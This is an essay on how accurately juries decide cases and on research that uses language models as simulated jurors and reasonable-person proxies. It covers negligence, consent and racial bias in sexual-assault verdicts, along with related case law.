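Judge and jury probably don't err independently, since they hear the same witnesses. If they agree in 78 trials out of 100, but a convincing liar or a mistaken eyewitness fools both of them in 10 of those, their average accuracy is at most 79%. The problem is worse for a machine that learned from judicial opinions, because it has probably learned judges' mistakes along with their skill. If such a machine agreed with judges in 95% of trials, the average accuracy of machine and judge could be as high as 97.5% or far lower, and a higher agreement rate would not show which.

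### Spencer's estimate

The statistician Bruce Spencer applied the same reasoning to both studies. He excluded hung juries, which raised agreement to 80% in the Chicago trials and 77% in the newer ones, and estimated jury accuracy at 89% and 87%. (The 89% matches the ceiling above only by coincidence.) He considered these estimates more likely to be too high than too low, provided that judges are on average at least as accurate as juries and that the errors of judge and jury are independent or tend to coincide.

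The condition about errors is easy to accept, but the one about judges is harder because it assumes part of what is in dispute. Spencer calculated that if judges are 10 percentage points more accurate than juries, his estimate of jury accuracy in the Chicago trials falls to 84%, and if they are 10 points less accurate, it rises to 94%. Someone who thinks the lenient juries were usually right therefore has no reason to treat 89% as an upper limit.

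Spencer distinguishes two senses of an accurate verdict. It can be the verdict that the law requires on the evidence presented, or the one that an impartial observer with perfect information would reach. If a burglar is guilty but the prosecution cannot prove it, an acquittal is correct in the first sense and wrong in the second. If a convincing liar persuades both judge and jury that an innocent person is guilty, they are both wrong in the second sense but may be right in the first. Spencer argues that his estimates hold for both senses. Neither sense covers justice, so a jury that acquits a guilty man out of mercy, against strong evidence, is wrong in both.

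For the trials of 2000 and 2001, Spencer also built a statistical model that inferred whether each defendant was guilty from the two verdicts and the two ratings of the evidence. The model estimated that juries were accurate in about 83% to 85% of cases and judges in 87% to 88%. In his preferred version, about 28 of every 100 defendants were not guilty. Juries convicted 7 of the not guilty and acquitted 10 of the guilty, while judges would have convicted 10 of the not guilty and acquitted one of the guilty.

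Judges do better than juries if all errors count equally, with about 11 mistakes against 17. But American law treats a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal. If one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, the ratio in an old legal maxim, then the juries' weighted total is (7 × 10) + 10 = 80 and the judges' is (10 × 10) + 1 = 101. The juries do better at any ratio above roughly two and a half to one. So a machine could be more accurate than a jury and still do more harm, if its extra accuracy came from convicting more people.

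These estimates are uncertain. The model assumes that the judge's verdict is independent of the jury's, given the defendant's true status and the strength of the evidence. False testimony would violate that assumption. Nobody knew the truth in any of the trials. The difference between how often judges and juries convict the innocent is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Spencer wrote that the estimates justified no action other than further study.

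### Leniency as a mistake and as the jury's job

In 19 of every 100 trials in the Chicago study, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and the study's central question is how to interpret these trials. Some may be cases of jury nullification, in which jurors disregard the law and acquit. Judges tell jurors to apply the law as instructed and do not usually mention that jurors can refuse. *Nullification at Work* (Hannaford-Agor and Hans, 2003) describes a November 2002 vote in South Dakota on a constitutional amendment that would have let defendants argue to a jury that the law itself was wrong.

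Leniency can be seen as a mistake. Elected legislators wrote the law, and jurors who set it aside for a likeable defendant may not do so for an unlikeable one who committed the same act. Prejudice can also affect whom jurors sympathize with. In September 1955, during the Chicago study, an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy. The men later admitted the killing to a magazine.

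The U.S. Supreme Court has supported the opposite view. In *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), the Court held that states must offer a jury trial in serious criminal cases, to protect people from oppression by the government. It said a defendant might prefer a jury's common sense to the "more tutored but perhaps less sympathetic reaction of the single judge". The Court cited Kalven and Zeisel, and concluded that when juries differ from judges they are usually "serving some of the very purposes for which they were created".

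Both views may exaggerate how often jurors defy the law. Hannaford-Agor and Hans looked for nullification in the trials of 2000 and 2001 and concluded that it was unlikely in the vast majority. Jurors who thought the law unfair did decide somewhat differently, but probably because that opinion affected how they read the evidence. If jurors are lenient mostly because they demand more proof than judges do, they are still following the law, which leaves the standard of proof open to interpretation.

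Jurors may also have noticed something that the judge missed. *Judges and Juries* (Givelber and Farrell, 2008) found that jurors were more willing to acquit when the defendant had a supporting witness, had no criminal record, or had refused a plea bargain, saying he was innocent. These facts had little effect on the judges. A defence witness's testimony is relevant evidence on any theory, and a judge who has stopped listening to such witnesses is making a mistake. Givelber and Farrell add that no data can show definitively whether the judge or the jury was right.

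Suppose a machine votes to convict in all 19 trials. If the juries were wrong to be lenient, the machine has avoided 19 errors, and grading it against jury verdicts would count its correct votes as mistakes. If juries are supposed to be more lenient than judges, the machine has removed the protection that the Supreme Court described, and its close agreement with judges is a reason not to use it. The constitutive view leads to the same conclusion more directly, since on that view "reasonable doubt" means what juries take it to mean, and the machine has convicted 19 people on too little proof.

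Legal doctrine does not determine which of these answers is correct. A prosecutor cannot appeal an acquittal, however strong the evidence, so all 19 acquittals would stand. Most of the machine's convictions would probably stand too, because the evidence persuaded an experienced trial judge. *Jury Decision Making* goes further, arguing that almost any verdict in a tried case is likely to be reasonable because one-sided cases seldom go to trial.

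It seems more sensible to correct the acquittals one at a time, keeping those that came from a stricter view of proof and reversing those that came from contempt for the victim. Mercy towards a guilty defendant is the hardest to classify, because the law forbids it as a ground for acquittal but leaves jurors free to act on it. Sorting the cases also requires knowing the jurors' reasons, which jurors don't have to give, and the Chicago study recorded only the judges' guesses about them.

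## Models that judge negligence as lay people do

Changing one fact in a case and keeping the rest the same can reveal more about jurors' reasons than the Chicago study did, because any consistent change in the verdicts must come from that fact. The law professor Christopher Jaeger used this method to test whether lay people care more about custom or cost when they judge negligence. Yonathan Arbel later gave Jaeger's cases to language models.

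### Custom and cost in four lawsuits

Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, recruited 99 Americans online to act as jurors in four invented lawsuits. In each, a company had decided against a precaution that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury. One defendant, a haulage firm, had bought chemical trucks reinforced only at the back. A driver whose tyre had burst swerved into the side of one, and the explosion severely burned him. The jurors read a standard Delaware instruction that defines negligence as a lack of ordinary care, then gave a verdict.

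Jaeger told jurors that either 10% or 90% of companies in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution, and whether the precaution was worth its cost under Hand's formula. In one lawsuit, trucks with reinforced sides would have saved other people an expected $50,000, and they cost either $25,000 or $75,000 more than the trucks the firm bought. Each juror saw all four combinations, each in a different lawsuit. The table gives the number of jurors, out of 99, who found the company negligent.

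| | Precaution worth its cost | Precaution not worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% would have taken it | 55 | 42 |
| 90% would have taken it | 76 | 76 |

Custom made a large difference. Cost made no difference when the precaution was common. When the precaution was rare, cost made a difference of 13 findings of negligence, but its overall effect was not statistically significant. Jaeger also asked the jurors how confident they were and combined the answers into a rating from 0 (certainly not negligent) to 21 (certainly negligent). Custom moved the average rating by 4.98 points, and cost moved it by 1.11.

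A second experiment, with 111 new jurors, made the difference in cost much larger. The precaution now cost either one-ninth or nine times the expected loss. Custom still moved the average rating, by about 3 points, and cost still had no effect.

Jurors disagreed more than the averages suggest. Only 19 of the first 99 followed custom in all four lawsuits, only 5 followed cost, and the other 75 fitted neither pattern. Forty-two jurors found the company negligent when the precaution was both rare and not worth its cost, so something besides custom and cost was influencing them.

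### The same lawsuits before seven models

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) reports three studies with a total of nearly 10,000 simulated decisions by eight models. A model accessed through a programming interface starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so Arbel treats each session as a separate experimental subject and randomly assigns it to one version of a case. For example, a session that has seen only the version with expensive trucks cannot adjust its answer to fit another session's answer about the cheap ones.

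In half the sessions, Arbel also gave the model a persona to play, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner with a high-school education who leans Democrat. The negligence study used seven models, 99 personas and Jaeger's four lawsuits. Arbel repeated everything without the personas, for a total of 5,544 planned decisions. The last column below divides the effect of custom by the effect of cost.

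| | Effect of custom (points) | Effect of cost (points) | Custom ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger's jurors | 4.98 | 1.11 | 4.5 |
| Models with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 | 2.2 |
| Models without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 | 1.3 |

Arbel calls a model aligned with people if its judgments shift in the same direction as theirs when a fact changes. The models did well on this test. All seven rated companies as more negligent when the precaution was common, and with personas, every model except Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave custom more weight than cost. Arbel finds this striking because law students learn the opposite order, which a model that only reproduced textbooks would have followed.

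The last column complicates this. The models exaggerated both effects, but they exaggerated the effect of cost more, and without personas they weighed the two almost equally. This put them somewhere between the jurors and the textbooks, and adding personas moved them towards the jurors. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal writing that cost ought to matter, or that people may care about it slightly and Jaeger's sample was too small to show it. Jaeger's second experiment counts against the second explanation, since a much larger difference in cost had no effect on a new group of jurors.

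The models may also have been exposed to the results during training, since Jaeger's article appeared several years before they did and prints the lawsuits in full beside the results. Random assignment stops a session from comparing two versions of a case, but it cannot rule out this earlier exposure. Arbel accepts that some leakage is possible. The inflated figures suggest that the models were not copying Jaeger's numbers, though a model could have retained the direction of a finding without its size.

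### One verdict, two grades

Suppose a machine finds the haulage firm negligent because 90% of its rivals buy the reinforced trucks, even though these cost $75,000 extra and would have saved only $50,000. On the same facts, 76 of Jaeger's 99 jurors found negligence, so the machine passes a test of agreement with lay judgment. But its verdict is wrong under Hand's formula, and its reasoning conflicts with *The T.J. Hooper*, in which Hand held that industry custom does not set the standard of care.

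Someone could reply that Hand allowed custom as evidence. Jaeger makes a similar point about the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which treats custom as relevant to negligence but not decisive, and finds lay judgment broadly consistent with the Restatement. The jurors did not treat custom as decisive. In a third experiment, which left out cost information, 29 of 60 jurors found the company negligent even though nobody else would have taken the precaution.

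If custom is only evidence, it should not matter to jurors who already know the risk and the cost of the precaution. Jaeger's jurors were given both figures and told to treat them as accurate. Custom still raised the number of negligence findings from 42 to 76 when the precaution was not worth its cost. It therefore affected their verdicts in its own right, which is hard to reconcile with Hand's opinion unless, as Tobia suggests, reasonable care depends partly on what people ordinarily do.

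If a jury had reached the verdict against the haulage firm, an appellate court would probably let it stand, since juries give no reasons and a departure from custom is some evidence of negligence. The same verdict from a machine that wrote out its reasoning would be more vulnerable on appeal, because the written reasons would show the doctrinal mistake in how much weight it gave to custom.

### The right direction at the wrong level

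Arbel's second study shows that agreement in direction guarantees little. It repeats an experiment from the law professor Roseanna Sommers's article *Commonsense Consent*, in which a customer buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give the item to charity. The clerk lies about the item in one version, passing off a camera as a bicycle, and about the points in the other.

Sommers's participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much the lie mattered to the customer and how far the customer had consented. They thought the lie about points mattered more than the lie about the item (6.31 against 5.46), yet they rated the customer's consent higher when the lie was about points (4.72 against 3.68). With personas, the models' average ratings followed the same pattern. For importance, they were 6.41 for points and 5.00 for the item, and for consent, 2.42 and 2.08.

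The models are aligned with people by Arbel's test. But a court has to decide whether the customer consented, and if a rating of 4 is the dividing line, lay people's ratings imply that the customer cheated of the points did consent, while the models' ratings imply that the customer did not. The models' answer matches the conventional legal view that a lie about something material to the buyer invalidates consent. Arbel speculates that companies' efforts to make their models ethically cautious have made the models strict about consent in general.

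Arbel concludes that the models are better at showing which factors tend to matter than how much they matter. That would help a plaintiff's lawyer decide whether to stress the defendant's break with custom or the low price of the precaution. It helps less with a verdict, which depends on the combined weight of the factors.

### Which people count

The third study, based on an experiment by Sommers and Meirav Furth-Matzkin, compares the models with both lay people and people with legal training. In the experiment, a consumer signs up after a salesperson and a flyer both promise that there is no fee, then discovers a $2.99 charge on every payment, which the fine print authorised. Participants rated how far the consumer had consented to the fee, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. Lay people saw more consent than the legally trained participants did and thought enforcement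 more likely, a tendency the researchers call contract formalism.

All eight models rated enforcement highest, consent next and fairness lowest, as lay people do. Arbel presents this as a lay pattern, but the lawyers ranked the three in the same order, so it cannot show which group the models resemble. The distance between the ratings is more informative. If c, f and e are a model's average ratings for consent, fairness and enforcement, and C, F and E are those of a human group, then

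distance = √[(c − C)² + (f − F)² + (e − E)²]

Five of the eight models were nearer to the lay people, and three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium) were nearer to the lawyers. Eight coin tosses produce five or more heads about 36% of the time, so this split is not evidence that models in general are nearer to lay people. Mistral Medium was nearer to the lawyers here but had come closest to Jaeger's jurors in the negligence study, so a court could not choose one "lay" model and use it for everything.

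A single distance also hides differences between the questions. On average, the models matched lay people on enforcement, fell between the two groups on consent, and rated the fee less fair than lay people did. Lay people may not be the right benchmark for all three questions. The public may be the right judge of whether the fee is fair, but whether a court would enforce it is a prediction about courts, which one would normally ask a lawyer to make.

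In a larger comparison, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) found more signs that models judge as lawyers do. They put Tobia's 13 questions about reasonable quantities, and 12 new ones, to 26 models and 500 people. About half of the people estimated reasonable amounts and the rest estimated ideal ones. The models' typical answers usually fell within the range of the human answers, but some of the model and human medians were far apart.

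| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues interpret these differences as a possible leaning towards government and business, though they did not design the questions to detect one. At least one difference has a simpler explanation. Federal law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, so the models may have been reproducing a rule that most of the human respondents had never heard of. The same may be true of the notice a landlord must give before entering a flat, where nearly every model answered 24 hours,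 the period some state statutes specify.

In such cases a model turns a standard back into a rule. The models' answers also varied much less than people's on most questions, and at least half of their answers on the price of a demonstration permit were exactly $50. But on immigration detention, the models' answers varied more than people's.

The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, the models scored 0.706 for people with a bachelor's degree and 0.687 for people without one, and the other gaps were smaller. The respondents' own answers differed significantly between groups on only three of the 25 questions. This is weak evidence of a skew, but a skew would be a serious concern on questions such as whether a police stop was reasonable, where the average lay view may differ from the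 view of the people the police stop most often.

A test designer has to choose the right question as well as the right people. Balagopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, showed some participants photographs of dogs and asked whether each dog looked aggressive. Others read a housing rule against aggressive dogs and said whether each dog broke it. The first group's descriptions implied more violations than the second group found. A machine trained on those descriptions would therefore enforce the rule more harshly than people who knew they were enforcing it. Jaeger's jurors gave verdicts under a jury instruction, so their answers suit a test of negligence better than survey answers about reasonable numbers of days.

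### Three kinds of standard

How much lay agreement should count depends on the kind of legal standard, and Arbel distinguishes three. A descriptive standard depends on what ordinary people actually think, as when a court decides whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer. Under such a standard, a machine that accurately predicts lay opinion has answered the legal question.

Arbel uses Hand's formula as an example of a normative standard because, under it, whether a precaution is worth its cost does not depend on what anyone believes. Lay agreement cannot settle such a question, but its role is to keep courts candid. If a judge rules that no reasonable person would have found a police search coercive when most lay people would have, the judge can defend the ruling as a choice of values but not as a report of public opinion.

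Arbel uses negligence in general as an example of a hybrid standard, since it depends on both what careful people do and what they ought to do. Lay opinion supplies the first part, and a human decision-maker supplies the second.

People disagree about which kind a given standard is. Arbel puts negligence among the hybrids and Hand's formula for negligence among the normative standards, so the lawsuit over the chemical trucks could belong to either. If Miller and Perry are right that only an ethical definition of reasonable care is acceptable, agreement with Jaeger's jurors gives a court no evidence about whether the firm was negligent. On the constitutive view, that agreement is nearly all a court could want. The experiments cannot settle which position is right, because the two sides would interpret the results differently.

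### A dictionary of lay opinion

Arbel proposes that judges consult a model as they would a dictionary, to check what ordinary people are likely to think before deciding the case themselves. The main example is *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), in which a television advertisement seemed to offer a fighter jet in exchange for points collected from Pepsi bottles. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the claim because "no reasonable, objective person" would have taken the advertisement as an offer. Arbel thinks she might have been less confident after consulting a panel of simulated teenagers, since teenagers were the advertisement's audience.

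Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) object to a related use of language models, interpreting contracts and statutes. They argue that the answers are too brittle to rely on, and that nobody has shown that they measure what users think they measure. Calling the model a dictionary answers the complaint that a machine should not make the final decision, but an unreliable dictionary still misleads the judge who makes it.

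Some of the evidence for brittleness comes from Arbel's own results. Removing the personas raised the effect of cost from 4.41 to 6.75 points. In the consent study, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro each followed the human pattern under one kind of prompt but not the other. The Pepsi case also requires the kind of answer the models give least well. A judge deciding whether any reasonable person could have believed the offer needs to know roughly how many teenagers would have believed it, not just whether a disclaimer would have reduced the number.

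Arbel's best reply is that the realistic alternative is often a guess. When the Federal Trade Commission reviewed its policy on "Made in USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a consumer survey that was about 25 years old. By one estimate, a new survey costs the federal government $65,000, and most litigants could not pay for one. A rough tool may well improve on a judge's intuition about people the judge seldom meets, at least in deciding which of two labels is more misleading.

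However, the only way to know whether the tool is right is to compare it with real people, as Arbel did with Jaeger's jurors. If a court has such a study, it hardly needs the simulation. Otherwise, it has to trust that the model's success on trucks and hidden fees carries over to fighter jets. The best-performing model changed from one study to the next, which is a reason to doubt that it does.

Arbel recommends that courts disclose the model, the prompt and the personas, and let both sides challenge them, perhaps under the federal rule on court-appointed experts. In important cases the court should also check the results against a survey. These precautions are sensible, but a party who disputes a simulated panel can still only run another one with a different prompt and argue about which prompt was fairer. A party disputing a dictionary's definition could look up the sentences in which people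 used the word.

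## Model jurors in a sexual-assault trial: is prejudice part of the standard?

Jaeger's jurors gave custom more weight than Hand would have liked, but few would call that a prejudice. Agreement with lay people is harder to defend as a goal when their verdicts depend on the defendant's race, as they did in one mock-jury experiment that researchers later repeated with language models.

### One transcript in 24 versions

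Fraser, Pica and Pozzulo (2023), in *Mock-Jurors' Judgements in a Sexual Assault Case*, had 752 university students read the transcript of a fictional trial and give a verdict. The defendant was either Black or white, and either a landscaper or a dentist. One person or five accused him, and the report came 5, 20 or 35 years after the alleged assault. The other details stayed the same in all 24 versions.

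Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, gave these transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-o1 and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model judged each version 32 times, with no memory of its earlier answers, for a total of 2,304 verdicts.

The models convicted in 21% of the trials, compared with 49% for the students, even though they rated the defendant's likelihood of guilt slightly higher, at an average of 64 out of 100 against the students' 59. Sun and colleagues infer that the models required more proof before convicting, which is arguably closer to what "beyond reasonable doubt" means. Real juries also seem to require more proof than judges do, so the models seem to have exaggerated a tendency of real juries.

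The table shows how each change in the transcript affected verdicts. The last column gives odds ratios, which compare the number of convictions per acquittal.

| Change in the transcript | Students' guilty verdicts | Models' odds of a guilty verdict |
|---|---|---|
| White defendant instead of Black | More | × 1.58 |
| Five accusers instead of one | More | × 18.16 |
| Dentist instead of landscaper | No clear change | × 1.25 |
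| Report after 5 years instead of 35 | No clear change | × 1.60 |

An odds ratio of 1.58 compares odds, so it does not mean that white defendants were 1.58 times as likely to be convicted. If the models convicted 17 of every 100 Black defendants, the odds of conviction would be 17 ÷ 83 = 0.205. Multiplying by 1.58 gives odds of 0.324 for white defendants, or about 24 convictions per 100. These rates are illustrative, but their average is close to the models' actual conviction rate of about 21%.

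The models therefore treated white defendants more harshly, as the students did, though in a pilot study with GPT-4o and Claude the effect was weaker than among the students. In the main experiment, Claude's estimates of guilt showed no significant race effect. This is poor evidence of impartiality, because the estimates hardly varied at all and Claude acquitted nearly every defendant, which left little room for bias to appear. When the defendant was a landscaper, Claude's odds of convicting were about a hundredth of GPT-o1's.

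Before each verdict, the models answered questions about the people in the case. They rated the white defendant as a more typical sex offender and as less credible, and Sun and colleagues think these ratings partly explain the race effect. The explanation is plausible but hard to test this way, since a model already inclined to convict might have given harsher ratings for that reason.

The models differed most clearly from the students in how they treated delay. They convicted more often when the accuser had reported the assault after 5 years than after 35, apparently because they treated the more recent memory as stronger. According to the researchers' summary for Carleton University, neither delay nor occupation influenced the students. In an earlier experiment by the same group, Pozzulo and Pica found to their surprise that people convicted more often after 25 years than after 15. Human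 jurors don't seem to have one consistent view of delay that a model could copy.

The occupation result is less certain. An odds ratio of 1.25 would change the students' conviction rate by only five or six percentage points, and an experiment with 752 people could easily miss that.

### Newer models on other cases

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. Researchers have tested some of the newer models as jurors, but on different cases, so their results do not show whether this race effect persists.

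In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) changed the order of incriminating and exonerating evidence in short criminal cases. The order affected GPT-4o's judgments of guilt, as it had affected people's. The effect was smaller in the newer GPT-5.2 but did not disappear. Changing the prompt to remove the bias had limited and inconsistent results.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 500 invented criminal cases. Each model played twelve jurors, whose politics ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose background was the opposite of their own and more lenient towards those who resembled them. For 15 of the 20 models, an emotional statement by the defendant made the average verdict more severe.

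Wu notes that psychologists have reported similar patterns in human jurors. But no human jurors took part in the study, and GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the defendants and the jurors' profiles. The models may have been acting out a language model's idea of a prejudiced juror. That differs from the prejudice that GPT-4o and GPT-o1 showed without being assigned a character.

### A prejudice that earns a good grade

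GPT-4o and GPT-o1 did well on race if the measure is agreement with lay verdicts. They also pass Arbel's test of direction on race, but they fail it on delay.

Doctrine gives almost the opposite grades. The defendant's race was no evidence of what he had done, so a verdict that depended on it was wrong in law whichever way it went. A long delay can weaken a witness's memory, and a juror may take that into account. A machine graded by lay verdicts would therefore gain marks for a prejudice and lose them for a permissible inference. (The inference can itself rest on a myth, if jurors assume that genuine victims always report at once.)

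One defence of the lay measure is that we can learn something about the world from the students' verdicts, such as which men commit this crime. The constitutive view is a bolder defence, which holds that no verdict is better than the students' own.

### The case for taking juries as they are

The constitutive view starts with who has the authority to decide what is reasonable. Legislatures could have tried to define reasonable doubt or reasonable care in detail, but they left both to citizens drawn from the community. Nobody can examine a trial afterwards and find how much doubt was really reasonable. On this view, if most jurors would doubt, the doubt is reasonable, and the minority who would convict have simply set the standard differently.

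Anyone who wants to remove the jurors' errors must first decide which of their reactions are errors. An engineer might start by removing the influence of race, then that of the defendant's occupation, pity for a frightened accuser and distrust of police witnesses. Each decision may be sensible, but the resulting standard is the engineer's. Unlike a juror, the engineer was never drawn from a jury list, and the defendant's lawyer had no chance to question or reject the engineer before the trial.

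Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were on a scale from 0 to 10. They then gave three models these people's demographic profiles and asked the models to respond as those jurors would. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the evidence 2.34 points lower than the people did, and Gemini 2.5 rated it 0.81 points higher. Harrington and Stillwell suspect that hidden instructions and content filters are partly responsible. A court that used Claude as a juror would adopt a more cautious standard of proof, even though nobody had argued for one.

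Harrington and Stillwell got better results by training an open model on the mock jurors' own answers. On the constitutive view, this is the right approach, and any prejudice the model picks up is part of the standard it is supposed to learn.

Courts have often protected verdicts in a way that seems to support the view. *The False Promise of Peña-Rodriguez* traces their reluctance to hear jurors' evidence against a verdict to an English case in which two jurors admitted that the jury had flipped a coin. Lord Mansfield refused to hear their evidence. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), jurors had allegedly been drunk or on drugs during the trial. The U.S. Supreme Court would not let other jurors testify about it, doubting that the jury system could survive "such efforts to perfect it".

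This history mostly shows that courts want verdicts to be final, but a final decision can still be wrong, as Hart's example of the scorer shows. The constitutive view also applies to only part of a sexual-assault trial, because whether the defendant committed the assault is a fact that a jury can get wrong. The jury is left to define only how much doubt is reasonable. To defend the race effect, a supporter of the view would have to say that the community has set one standard of proof for white defendants and another for Black ones.

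### The reasonable racist

The law professor Jody Armour examined a similar defence in his article *Race Ipsa Loquitur* (1994) and developed the analysis in his book *Negrophobia and Reasonable Racism* (1997). In his example, a woman is withdrawing money in a bank lobby late on a rainy night when a young Black man walks in and reaches inside his coat. She shoots him. He was reaching for his wallet, and he dies holding his bank card. She pleads self-defence, which requires an honest and reasonable belief that she was about to be attacked, and her lawyer argues that most Americans would have been afraid too.

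Armour calls the person who makes this argument the "Reasonable Racist" and admits that the argument has more legal support than one might think. In a 1990 survey, more than half of Americans agreed that Black people tend to be prone to violence. Courts have long described the reasonable person as "the average man" or "the man in the street", and jurors often decide what was reasonable by imagining themselves in the defendant's place. If a community's typical reaction sets the standard, the woman should be acquitted.

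Armour's reply begins with a seventeenth-century shopkeeper who shoots an old woman because he takes her for a witch. His neighbours would have shared his fear, but that does not make it accurate. The shopkeeper can still say that he was no worse than anybody else, so Armour also needs to answer the claim that typical errors deserve no blame. He does so with *The T.J. Hooper*, where Hand refused to let a whole trade's neglect define reasonable care, which shows that courts can require more than typical conduct.

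Armour finds the court's higher standard in social morality, the principles a community has committed itself to in its constitution, laws and public arguments. He distinguishes this from popular morality, which is what most people think at a particular time. During the Second World War, Americans widely accepted the internment of Japanese Americans, but the country later apologised and paid compensation because of principles it had already held. A court that rejects the woman's defence likewise holds the community to its own commitment to equal treatment.

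An engineer who removes the effect of race from a model's verdicts is applying a principle that the jurors' own community wrote into its constitution. This is the most effective answer to the charge that correcting jurors means imposing an outsider's values. It works less well for the defendant's occupation or his tears in the witness box, because the community has made no comparable promise about those.

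Armour also considers the "Intelligent Bayesian", who claims to rely on crime statistics rather than prejudice. Someone might defend a model that treats white men as likelier sex offenders in the same way. Armour compares two drawers of 1,000 marbles each, one with one red marble and the other with twelve. A marble from the second drawer is twelve times as likely to be red, but the chance is still only 1.2%, so the statistic gives no good reason to fear an individual.

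That is a good answer to a frightened person in a bank lobby, but not to a juror, because evidence multiplies the juror's starting odds. Suppose the testimony is 1,000 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. A juror who starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability of guilt ends up at 50%, and one who starts at 12 in 1,000 ends up at 92%. A difference between groups could therefore decide the case even if the statistics were accurate. The better objection is that it is unjust to send a man to prison because of what other people of his race have done.

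### Racial bias in the jury room

The U.S. Supreme Court had to choose between protecting verdicts and rejecting prejudice in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017). Lee (2017) recounts the facts in a commentary on the case. Two teenage sisters identified Miguel Peña-Rodriguez as the man who had sexually assaulted them at the racetrack where he worked, and a jury convicted him on some of the charges. Afterwards, two jurors told his lawyer that another juror, a former law-enforcement officer, had said during deliberations, "I think he did it because he's Mexican". The same juror dismissed the defendant's alibi witness as "an illegal", although the witness had testified that he was a lawful permanent resident.

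The Colorado courts refused to consider this evidence because of the no-impeachment rule, which generally bars jurors from testifying about their deliberations. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that courts must set the rule aside when a juror clearly states that he relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict. Kennedy treated the drunken jurors in *Tanner* as an aberration, but called racial bias "a familiar and recurring evil". Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in dissent that other rules of confidentiality have no such exception. If a prosecution witness confessed to a priest that he had lied out of racial hatred, the defendant could not make the priest testify.

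The decision is hard to reconcile with the pure constitutive view. If a verdict could not be wrong, the Court would have had no reason to ask what motivated it. The Court also did not ask whether most jurors in Colorado would have agreed with the former officer.

But a more moderate version of the view is compatible with the case. The Court let the trial court hear the evidence, and the usual remedy for a biased jury is a trial before another jury. The Court did not substitute its own verdict or estimate what unprejudiced jurors would have decided. On this reading, the law disqualifies some jurors from speaking for the community, but the community still sets the standard.

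The exception is also narrow. Lee doubts that it will catch much, since most prejudiced jurors keep their views to themselves or do not know they hold them. *The False Promise of Peña-Rodriguez* reports that in the decision's first four years, only one court used it to order a new criminal trial. Another court ruled that the test was not met when a foreperson accused Black jurors of protecting their "black brothers". Columbia Law Review's *No-Impeachment Rule* notes that the Court confined the exception to racial bias, a limit that commentators have questioned.

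### What a machine could do better

Researchers found the students' race effect by showing different people the same trial with one detail changed. A court cannot do this with a real jury, which hears a case once, but it could easily run the case through a machine a hundred times with a Black defendant and a hundred times with a white one. A defence lawyer would then not have to wait for one juror to make a prejudiced remark and another to report it.

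Such a test also doesn't require knowing whether the defendant is guilty, because two transcripts that differ only in his race should get the same verdict either way. This is a strong argument for holding machines to a higher standard than juries, since prejudice is easier to find in a machine than in a jury.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to acquitting everybody, and a machine that does so passes a test of equal treatment. Equal treatment is one requirement of a good verdict, but it leaves open how much evidence should be enough to convict. In October 2025, three AI systems acted as the jury in a mock trial at the University of North Carolina. They unanimously acquitted a Black teenager accused of robbery, according to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025). The case was based on a real one in which the judge had found the defendant guilty. The AI systems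 may have avoided a mistake the judge made, or they may just have been reluctant to convict anyone.

Sun and colleagues list other possible advantages. Machines do not suffer from hearing disturbing evidence, nobody can intimidate or bribe them, and they may be better at following complicated instructions. They are also more consistent. The students' estimates of guilt had standard deviations between 22 and 32 points, depending on the version, while the models' ranged from 2.7 to 11.8.

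Lower variation means less noise, which is unwanted disagreement between deciders on the same case. A defendant is better off if the verdict does not depend on which jurors are chosen. But consistency does not reduce shared bias, an error that deciders make in the same direction. Twelve jurors may disagree about a stereotype and argue about it, whereas if every court used the same model, every defendant would face the same stereotype.

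### Sorting the influences

The corrected verdict is a compromise between copying juries and replacing them. It keeps the community's judgment and removes only the influences that the community's own law condemns. Working out how much this removes requires sorting the influences on jurors.

| Influence on the verdict | How American law treats it | Corrected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant's race | Rejects it | Remove |
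| Facts learned outside the courtroom, or evidence the judge excluded | Rejects them | Remove |
| Strength of the evidence, credibility of witnesses | Accepts them | Keep |
| Jurors' common sense and experience of life | Accepts them | Keep |
| A demanding view of reasonable doubt | Accepts it | Keep |
| Accusations by other people | Admits them in some cases and excludes them in others | Open |
| Delay in reporting | Lets jurors weigh it | Open |
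| Defendant's occupation | Does not treat it as proof of guilt, but rarely asks whether it mattered | Open |
| Order of the evidence | Fixes the order, but does not intend it to matter | Open |
| Defendant's remorse or emotion | Lets jurors see it, but seldom tells them what to make of it | Open |
| Mercy | Forbids it as a ground for acquittal, but lets the acquittal stand | Open |

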